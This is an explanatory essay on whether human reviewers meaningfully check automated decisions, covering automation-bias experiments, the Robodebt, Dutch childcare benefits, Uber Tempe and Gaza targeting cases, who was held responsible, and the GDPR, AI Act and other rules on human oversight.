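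Reviewing difficult cases a second time is expensive. Former insurance executives told ProPublica that processing a denial the normal way, with a nurse and a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests on Cigna's list. Cigna, which denied 300,000 claims in two months, could still have afforded a second review of a sample of 300.

### What appeals leave out

An organisation can count reversals on appeal at no extra cost, but few people appeal, and those who do are unusual. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial. Customers of American insurers appealed about 0.2% of the more than 49 million denials in 2021, according to federal data that PBS reported.

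Suppose 5% of the 300,000 Cigna patients appealed and 80% of them won. We would know that 12,000 denials were wrong and 3,000 were right. The other 285,000 would remain untested, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 4% to 99%. People may be more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, which would put the true share well below 80%. But they may also give up on a strong case because the bill is small.

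The result also depends on who decides the appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying that his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside doctor then ruled that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. Anyone counting only internal appeals would have recorded the original denial as correct.

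A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer was careless, because the person may have sent new evidence. Appeals also reveal very little about errors in people's favour. Before 2014, Cigna paid every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the file, and patients had no reason to complain. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska write that Poland's profiling tool deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal. A lack of reversals there would not be evidence of careful review.

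### Experiments that found no automation bias

In an experiment, researchers know which outputs are wrong because they chose them. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three such experiments in the Netherlands. They gave people a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had.

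Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in either experiment. The 605 participants in the first and the 904 in the second were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. But those in the second were more likely to follow advice that fitted an ethnic stereotype, such as a prediction that a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority would perform badly. It made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

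The third experiment, run shortly after the childcare benefits affair, involved 1,345 civil servants. It found no automation bias either, and the civil servants did not follow stereotyped advice more readily. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the affair had made the civil servants more aware of discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the affair from other differences between civil servants and the public.

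These results show that people did not trust an algorithm more than an expert, but not that they would catch an algorithm's errors. Someone who deferred equally to both would produce the same results and still approve whatever the algorithm proposed.

### Professionals who overrode an AI and were still influenced by it

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, described by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. Of the professionals, 460 received no AI advice, 474 received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly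 favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They would mostly have earned more money by following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a system's advice, rather than automation bias.

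The discriminatory AI still changed the outcome. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI, that bias disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI, they favoured men. They were also just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. An auditor who looked only at the override rate would have seen people rejecting nearly half of the advice and might have concluded that the check was working.

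Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest one reason why. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports this for hiring and lending decisions made with little information, though a real recruiter could also meet the applicants.

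### Doctors with wrong advice

Medical experiments have produced stronger evidence of automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI, as *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated far fewer mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong:

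| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. These error rates don't apply directly to hospitals, because the AI was simulated and almost a third of its later suggestions were wrong. If the AI made fewer mistakes, radiologists might be even less alert to them.

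Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either correct advice or advice with serious errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted it, and those with the flawed advice scored significantly lower for their reasoning. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the effect.

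*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in a simulation, incorrect AI recommendations made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were unaided. The same review reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations of the output do not reliably help.

A trial with real patients found no sign of this deference. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors whose patients had used a chatbot with those of other doctors. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, and diagnoses, tests and treatments did not differ significantly. The doctors therefore don't seem to have copied the chatbot's content. But the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial didn't measure how many the doctors would have caught.

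### The effort of correcting an error

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested what makes reviewers accept wrong suggestions. They asked 2,784 Americans to check carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers varied whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong, whether participants who flagged an error also had to correct it, and whether they could earn a bonus for accuracy.

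Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply the correction. The bonus had no consistent effect. Their attitude to AI, which the researchers had measured a week earlier, predicted their performance best, and sceptics caught errors more reliably. These were online workers with little at stake, but an official who has to write a report after each override faces a similar incentive. An organisation could therefore lower its override rate by adding a form, without improving the system.

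In these experiments, the share of errors that people catch depends heavily on the task, the effort and the person, so we can't apply a figure from radiologists to officers in Gaza or clerks in Poland. An organisation that wants to know how well its reviewers catch errors has to test them on their own cases.

### When an unused power to override is still control

A reviewer who never overrides anything may still control a system. Crick explains an influential account of meaningful human control, by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, which sets two conditions, neither of which requires anyone to intervene. The system must respond to relevant human reasons, which they call tracking. It must also be possible to trace its behaviour to people who understand their role and can bear responsibility.

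Suppose a city official rejects every computer-drafted building permit that lacks a fire inspection. After a few months, the developers change the software so that it always requests an inspection first, and the rejections stop. The official's standard now shapes every permit, even though the override rate is zero. The city could show this with the early rejections, the record of the software change and a sample of recent permits. In a city that has never rejected a permit and has no such history, an override rate of zero is much weaker evidence of control.

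An official who has changed decisions in the past may still miss a new kind of error. To test this, the city would need to plant such errors in an ordinary week's work. It would also have to let the official's override go through the usual process, because a reviewer may spot an error and be unable to stop it, as Colleen Taylor was in Robodebt. Useful records would therefore show what happened after each objection, including whether the decision changed and whether the person who objected suffered for it.

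The test also has to resemble the emergency. On the night of the Tempe crash, the safety operator took control within three seconds of an alert, but this did not show that she would notice a pedestrian without one.

One good test result does not stay valid indefinitely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people who rely on automation for long periods lose the skills they need to oversee it, and recommends that they regularly do the underlying work without it. Reviewers who override a system every week get at least some practice. Those who never override it need more frequent tests, because their normal work would not reveal that they had lost the ability.

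## Who was held responsible

Prosecutors, parliaments and courts have dealt with the four episodes, but Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in Tempe, appears to be the only reviewer convicted of a crime. Her case fits an idea that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish developed from the history of accidents.

A moral crumple zone is a human who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that folds up in a collision to protect the driver. Blaming the person protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry.

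Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A control room light showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close, so the operators believed it was shut. They cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. On Flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. In both accidents the people at the controls made mistakes, but others had chosen their instruments and training.

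Elish's claim that people "may" misattribute responsibility in this way is hard to disprove. We can test a stronger version, that blame will fall on the person nearest to the failure, however little control they had, while the organisation behind the system faces only light consequences.

### The conviction of Rafaela Vasquez

Maricopa County, where the Tempe crash happened, first passed the case to prosecutors in neighbouring Yavapai County because Maricopa had once run a public safety campaign with Uber. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She did not explain why. The case went back to Maricopa County, where prosecutors charged Vasquez in September 2020 with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum sentence of one year in prison, according to KTNV's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman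 pleads guilty*.

On July 28, 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Under the plea agreement, the offence becomes a misdemeanour if she completes probation. Her lawyers had told the court that she was checking work messages, according to Fox News' *Uber driver behind wheel fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty*. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether she was checking work messages or how much Uber's decisions had contributed.

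Motor Authority, citing a local television station, reported that prosecutors did not file more serious charges because the NTSB had found that the main cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. Polk made the decision on Uber eight months before the board adopted its findings, so they can't explain it. The finding would also seem to support more serious charges against Vasquez.

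A more likely explanation is that the case against Vasquez was much easier to prove. Prosecutors had a video of her looking down. At Uber, different managers made several decisions that played a part, including removing the second operator and failing to check the camera footage, and it is hard to show that any one decision caused the death.

Uber faced other consequences. Arizona suspended its testing, the company settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks on undisclosed terms, and it sold its self-driving division in 2020. But only Vasquez got a criminal record. Elish's prediction therefore holds for the criminal case, but Vasquez had more control than the word "crumple" suggests, since her brakes worked and she had a clear view. The job itself limited her, because few people could do it well for hours on end, and she had made it harder by streaming a show.

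### The Dutch cabinet resigned, and prosecutors declined to investigate

Senior politicians took the blame for the Dutch childcare benefits affair. The junior finance minister, Menno Snel, resigned in December 2019. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned on January 15, 2021, and Eric Wiebes, who had earlier overseen the tax authority, left politics immediately. Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, had stepped down as Labour leader the day before.

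The resignation had limited consequences for the cabinet. An election was already due in two months, and the ministers stayed on as caretakers. Rutte's party again won the most seats, and he led the next government.

The Dutch data protection authority fined the finance ministry €2.75 million in December 2021 for the benefits office's unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, and €3.7 million in April 2022 for the FSV blacklist. The total, €6.45 million, equals the basic €30,000 compensation for 215 parents. Such fines go to the treasury, so one part of the state was paying another. Their main effect was to officially establish that the ministry had broken the law.

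No official appears to have been prosecuted. The finance ministry itself reported the tax authority to prosecutors in May 2020 over possible discrimination and extortion by officials, but in January 2021 the prosecution service declined to open a criminal investigation. Under Dutch law, an official commits extortion only by demanding money that they know is not owed. Such knowledge would have been difficult to prove, since the highest administrative court had upheld the full repayment rule until October 2019. The Dutch state is immune from prosecution.

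The officials who checked flagged files therefore did not become a "moral crumple zone", a term for people who take the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. Ministers did lose their posts, though some only briefly, and nobody received a criminal penalty.

### Two settlements for Robodebt's victims

In November 2020, the Australian government agreed to repay A$751 million it had unlawfully collected, plus A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. The royal commission then made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two claimants, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, used them in September 2024 to challenge the 2020 settlement as too low. The two sides reached a new agreement after mediation in July 2025.

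Federal Court judge Jonathan Beach approved the Robodebt settlement on June 23, 2026. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), he called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration and an abrogation of ministerial responsibility". The government will pay up to A$548.5 million more, of which A$475 million is for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs.

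A litigation funder receives A$35 million of the compensation money. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the remainder averages roughly A$3,500 each. People can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 if the government took money they did not owe. Others with a debt based on averaging can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss.

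Claimants can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a debt contributed to that death. According to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, payments are expected to begin before the end of 2026, and Beach cites an estimate that the last will be made by July 2028. The New Daily reports that the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings it had expected.

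The new agreement also settled a claim that individual officials had committed misfeasance in public office. This requires an official to have acted unlawfully, and to have known of or been recklessly indifferent to both the unlawfulness and the likely harm. The claimants accused the holders of five senior posts, including the head of the Department of Human Services and its chief lawyer, but no compliance officers. Beach thought it would have been "smooth sailing" to hold the government liable for its public servants' actions, but proving what each official knew would have been harder. Because the case settled, no court decided whether any of the five had committed misfeasance.

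### The inquiries into individual officials

Two other bodies did make findings about individuals, and both looked at managers and other senior people:

| | Code of conduct inquiry, 2024 | Anti-corruption inquiry, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People examined | 16 current and former public servants | A former prime minister and five senior public servants |
| Adverse findings | 12 people, who had breached the code 97 times | Two people, for serious corrupt conduct |
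| Consequences | Reprimands, fines or demotions recommended for four | No referral to prosecutors |

The Australian Public Service Commission, which ran the first inquiry, named only two of the 12, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, both former heads of the Department of Human Services. Together they accounted for 25 breaches. Among other things, Campbell had not responded sufficiently to some whistleblower complaints in early 2017, around the time of Colleen Taylor's letter. Both women had left their posts, so the commission could not punish them. They need only disclose the finding, if asked, when seeking public service work in the next five years.

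The commission contrasted these failures with "front-line staff and more junior officers" who raised their concerns properly and were ignored. It judged the people nearest to the debts more favourably than anyone else, which is the reverse of what Elish's idea predicts.

The royal commission had referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of its report. They included Scott Morrison, who took the scheme to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister. The anti-corruption commission published its conclusions on March 11, 2026 (National Anti-Corruption Commission, *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading other officials, and that Serena Wilson of the Department of Social Services had done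 so by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four of corruption.

Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face trial. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, because a criminal court could not use key admissions they made during the investigation. An inquiry that can force people to answer often learns more than the police would, but those answers may not be usable to convict them.

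The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) found that Morrison was not corrupt. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that it attributed his failure to realise that officials' advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), Morrison says the outcome clears him of misleading Cabinet. But a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt, and three months later Beach still quoted at length from the royal commission's criticism that Morrison had not asked why the legal advice had changed.

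The attorney-general told parliament in March 2026 that every investigation arising from the royal commission had finished, and none had led to criminal charges. Centrelink had taken A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's account without warning in 2017. She told reporters that the lack of consequences was "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

### In Gaza, the soldiers face investigation for speaking

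In Israel, officials have sought action against the soldiers who described the target approvals and the filmmakers who recorded them. By mid-September 2026, the army was examining whether the film "NAZA" had used classified material and wanted help from Shin Bet, the domestic security agency. *IDF seeks Shin Bet help probing NAZA film, possible classified leaks* (Yehoshua, 2026) reports that Shin Bet was still waiting for a formal request. *Naza controversy* (Swan, 2026) reports that the army was also considering legal action against the filmmakers.

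The culture minister, Miki Zohar, went further and asked Shin Bet to investigate the directors, Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor, for alleged treason. i24NEWS's *Miki Zohar asks Shin Bet to investigate Yuval Abraham, Rachel Szor* (2026) reports that he thought it "very possible" they would end up in prison. Al-Monitor's *Gaza documentary sparks political storm in Israel* (2026) describes a mural in southern Israel that shows the directors with red targets next to them and the word "traitors" across their faces.

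On October 11, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked the army's chief of staff, the head of Shin Bet and the state attorney to investigate the film's participants and prosecute them, according to The Straits Times' *Netanyahu demands probe into sources of award-winning Gaza film* (2026). The alleged crimes included security offences and criminal defamation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu demands investigation into 'NAZA' documentary participants*. These accusations are difficult to combine because invented testimony can't give away a real secret. A prosecution for leaking would therefore tend to confirm that at least part of the film is true.

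It is unclear whether any of this will lead to a trial. The Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat reported in September that the army's chief lawyer saw no legal basis for a prosecution.

All of these steps concern what the soldiers said or how the film was made. The army has not said how many of its own reviews of strikes covered the approvals. It also denies that the checks failed, and someone must accept that a check failed before anyone can be blamed for it. Elish's prediction therefore remains untested in Gaza.

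The army's denial would make it easy to blame the officers if investigators later confirm that they relied on Lavender's lists alone. The army could say that they broke its rules, although the officers say they were following instructions. The threat of prosecution also discourages other officers from coming forward to support or contradict either account.

### Why ministers took the blame in the welfare cases

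The welfare scandals differed from the Tempe crash in ways that could explain why blame moved up the hierarchy. The crash involved one operator and one moment, and video captured both. The benefits schemes ran for years and involved thousands of small decisions, so no single official stood out. In much of Robodebt, there was no official to blame for the calculation. Memos also linked the schemes to the people who had designed them.

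The type of inquiry probably mattered as well. A criminal court tries the people prosecutors charge, and needs proof of what each of them did and knew. A royal commission or a parliamentary committee can ask why a policy existed, and ministers in Australia and the Netherlands are expected to answer for their departments. With so few cases, we can't tell which of these differences was decisive.

Before any minister took the blame, however, both governments blamed benefit recipients. The Dutch office assumed that parents with large debts had acted with intent or gross negligence, and Centrelink treated silence as grounds for a debt. Recipients had even less control over the system than the officials did. If "the nearest human" includes the person the decision is about, Elish's prediction fits the first years of both scandals quite well. It took journalists, lawyers and the victims years to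 shift the blame.

### Whether a nominal reviewer can fairly be blamed

The main argument against blaming a nominal reviewer is that people are responsible only for what they could have prevented. If a clerk must approve 400 decisions a day without seeing the files, a more careful clerk in the same job would let the same errors through, so the first clerk's carelessness makes no difference to the victims.

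The clerk could have refused, but refusing can harm the clerk and may achieve nothing if someone else takes over the work. Jeannie-Marie Blake, the Robodebt officer who is suing the government, alleges that when she objected in 2016, her team leader told her she could carry on, ask for a transfer or find a job outside the public service, Neilson reports. If her account is correct, none of these options would have stopped any of the debts.

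Luck is a further reason for caution, because other Uber operators also broke the phone rule and at worst lost their jobs. When Vasquez broke it, perhaps more seriously, a woman was crossing the road. An employer that gives a tedious job to many people can predict that some of them will stop paying attention, but not which of them will be looking away when a hazard appears. The employer is therefore better placed than any of them to prevent an accident.

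The case for blaming a reviewer begins with the fact that other people take a signature to mean that someone has looked at the decision. A commander may order a strike, or a patient may give up on a claim, because of that assumption. A reviewer who knowingly signs without checking anything misleads those people, which is wrong even if a proper check would have changed nothing.

What the reviewer knew also matters. The Dutch officials did not know why the model had selected a family, so it would be unfair to blame them for a biased selection. It is fairer to blame them for stopping a benefit without sending the reminder the law required, at least where their work instructions allowed them to send one. By his own account, B., the Israeli officer, knew that about one target in ten was wrong and that his check added nothing, and an error meant that someone died. Orders can excuse much of what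 an official does in an office, but they are a much weaker excuse for approving a killing on evidence nobody has read.

Both sides also make arguments about incentives. If the reviewer takes all the blame, a nominal check protects the employer at little cost. Suppose a real review costs $20 and a signature costs 20 cents. An employer that expects the reviewer to answer for any mistake has little reason to pay for the real review. But reviewers who could never be blamed would have less reason to object, and objections like Taylor's later helped to show what senior officials had been told.

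This conflict is smaller than it looks, because blaming one party does not make another less responsible. Uber, for example, remains responsible for leaving Vasquez alone in the car and rarely checking the footage, even if she is held responsible for looking away. The outcome in Tempe was unfair mostly because prosecutors charged only her.

A written rule should also count for less if the employer did not enforce it. Uber banned phones, and the Israeli army says it required an independent examination of every target. If an employer knows that staff ignore such a rule, and relies on the speed or savings that result, it shares responsibility for the breach. The employer usually holds the records that would show this, such as supervision logs and work targets, so a reviewer may need a court or an inquiry to obtain them for their defence.

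## What the law now requires of a human reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people in the European Union special rights when a machine alone makes an important decision about them. Courts and regulators there have therefore had to work out when a human reviewer is involved enough that the machine is not deciding alone.

### Article 22 and the token human

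Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is one example. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, explained in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that this right is a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it.

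The ban does not apply if a contract with the person makes the automated decision necessary, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" in Article 22 had long worried lawyers, according to *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from Cloisters, a London barristers' chambers. Suppose a bank's program rejects loan applications and a clerk presses "confirm" on each one. Read literally, Article 22 would not apply, because a human took part. The applicant could then be worse off than if the program had decided alone, because the bank would need none of the three exceptions and the applicant couldn't demand human intervention.

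European data regulators tried to close this gap with guidelines finalised in February 2018, though these do not bind courts. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the human's part in a decision must be more than symbolic, and that the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A decision still counts as automated unless a person with the power to change it really considers it, which lawyers call meaningful human involvement.

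### The SCHUFA judgment: a score can be the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the loan decisions.

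In December 2023, the CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a decisive role in whether a loan is granted. Article 22 then forbids the calculation unless an exception applies. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Without this ruling, nobody would have to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA could reply that it had not made the decision and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

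The CJEU did not examine what bank staff did with the scores, and it set no test for real human involvement. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment as covering banks whose staff took part but nearly always followed the score. On that reading, a very low override rate can make a decision subject to Article 22, even if the staff were careful. Poland's employability profiles, which clerks rarely changed, might well have counted as decisions.

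The Dutch benefits model is harder to classify. Officials often did not cut the benefit after reviewing a case, so the score did not determine the outcome. But the model also delayed payments without human approval, so a court could treat the selection itself as a decision.

SCHUFA supplied its scores to other companies. The CJEU's reasoning relied partly on the involvement of three parties, so it is less clear how far the ruling covers a score that an organisation calculates for its own staff to use. Hamburg's data protection commissioner quickly drew a parallel between credit agencies and AI systems that prepare decisions for people, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

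### The Uber ruling: the company has to show what its reviewers did

The Amsterdam court of appeal looked more closely at the reviewers. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud after its software flagged them. Uber said a specialised team had investigated each case, looked at facts beyond the software's signal, and closed an account only if two employees agreed. A lower court had accepted this review as meaningful, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

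In April 2023, the appeal court disagreed about three of the four drivers. It found that the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions or what qualifications and knowledge they had. The court also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted these drivers or let them give their side.

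The fourth driver lost on this point. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the court thought it plausible that a human had really intervened.

Uber described the same two-person procedure for all four drivers, so the procedure alone did not persuade the court. In the fourth case, there was evidence that an employee had a chance to learn something from information the software did not have. An interview is useful evidence of that, but the interviewer may have already decided or may lack the power to keep the account open. Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "meaningful human review". It also said the rulings concerned only a few British drivers from 2018 to 2020.

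The appeal court ruled that trade secrets did not justify withholding an explanation of the algorithms, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). But it limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this limit, because someone may need the explanation just as much when a human formally makes a decision that an algorithm has largely determined. Austria's data protection authority had taken the broader view in 2020.

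In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) from CNIL, the French regulator. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers over suspected fraud, and when it suspended or permanently removed them over low customer ratings. Uber denies ever having automated permanent deactivations, according to Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026), and will appeal, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

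The authority found no reviewer at all, so we can infer little from the fine about how it would treat a reviewer who merely clicks "confirm". Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that European regulators plan a joint enforcement action in 2027 on automated decisions in recruitment, and employers may learn more then.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, also regulates the design of the system. Its strictest general rules cover "high-risk" uses, including hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Under Article 14, the developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able, as far as appropriate, to:

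- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the act calls "automation bias"
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system safely, for example with a stop button

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

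Crick values Article 14 because it sets out what oversight consists of and does not treat a human's presence as sufficient. But the part on automation bias is weak because it requires the developer only to enable overseers to be aware of the bias, and awareness does not ensure that they resist it. In a European Commission experiment, recruiters and bankers followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one despite a warning.

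Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, writes that most global companies will have to comply by December 2027, and complains that nobody has explained exactly how to comply or how to enforce the article.

The Dutch benefits model learned from examples and was used to help decide who received public money, so it would probably count as high-risk. Robodebt might fall outside the act entirely. The lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted by IDM, notes that it was not technically an AI system, and the act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules people have written. Dividing a year's income by 26 is such a rule, even if it causes great harm.

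### Britain: a clearer definition and a weaker ban

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". This puts the European regulators' idea into statute, so a decision is still solely automated if a clerk clicks "confirm" without thinking about it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make further rules about what counts as meaningful involvement.

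The same act made automated decisions much easier to justify. The general ban now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. An organisation can leave most other significant decisions to a machine if it informs the person and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Computer Weekly reported that Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a committee in November 2025 that the act and the government's commercial outlook had "decimated" people's protections. That is a fair description of the change to the ban, but the act improved the definition.

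British organisations therefore have less need for a token reviewer to get around a ban. They may still want one, because the new safeguards do not apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement.

The British data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, described the reviewer's job in guidance on AI that it wrote before the act. Reviewers should weigh up the system's recommendation rather than routinely apply it, and consider all the available input data and other relevant factors. They should also have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.

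Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed going further in September 2026. It said that a human's presence is not enough, and that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not just a product of the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer needs authority and time.

The committee also wants prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and a duty to tell people when AI is used in decisions that significantly affect them, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). That duty matters for human review because people who don't know software was involved have no reason to ask whether anyone checked the decision. The government had two months to respond and made no commitments by the deadline, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint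 Committee on Human Rights*.

### Australia's unfinished reform, and Colorado's presumption

The Robodebt royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. According to IDM, people would have a clear path to a review, and departments would explain on their websites, in plain language, how they use automated decisions. Departments would also make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and a national body would monitor and audit the systems.

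In the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), the government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle, and committed to developing such a framework. Three years later, the framework does not appear to have become law. A narrower change to the Privacy Act takes effect on December 10, 2026. Organisations that the act covers will have to disclose in their privacy policies when they use computer programs to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people.

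Publishing the rules would probably have done more to stop Robodebt than requiring a human reviewer, because the manual programme of 2015 already had one. An outside expert could have compared the instructions on averaging with the Social Security Act and found the fault without opening anyone's file.

Rules that Colorado's attorney general adopted in November 2026 presume that a score influenced a hiring decision if the reviewer saw it (Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*). An employer can rebut this presumption with evidence of an independent review. The rules are not yet final, and a court order has put enforcement on hold.

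### The duty to verify a target

The AI Act exempts systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes. The main rule on checking targets is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. They must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

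Neither Israel nor the United States has ratified the protocol. But the International Committee of the Red Cross considers that the duty to verify is part of customary law, which binds states even if they have not ratified a treaty.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so the law sets no minimum time. An officer might lawfully approve an attack within seconds on a squad that is about to fire a rocket. A 20-second check of a man asleep at home is much harder to defend if someone had time to open his file. In Minab, where the United States chose when to attack, looking at a recent satellite image was very probably feasible.

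The duty to verify falls on people, but the protocol does not specify how much of the work they can leave to software. A commander who relies on a well-tested system might satisfy that duty, but would have a much weaker case if they knew that the system was wrong about one person in ten and could have checked further.

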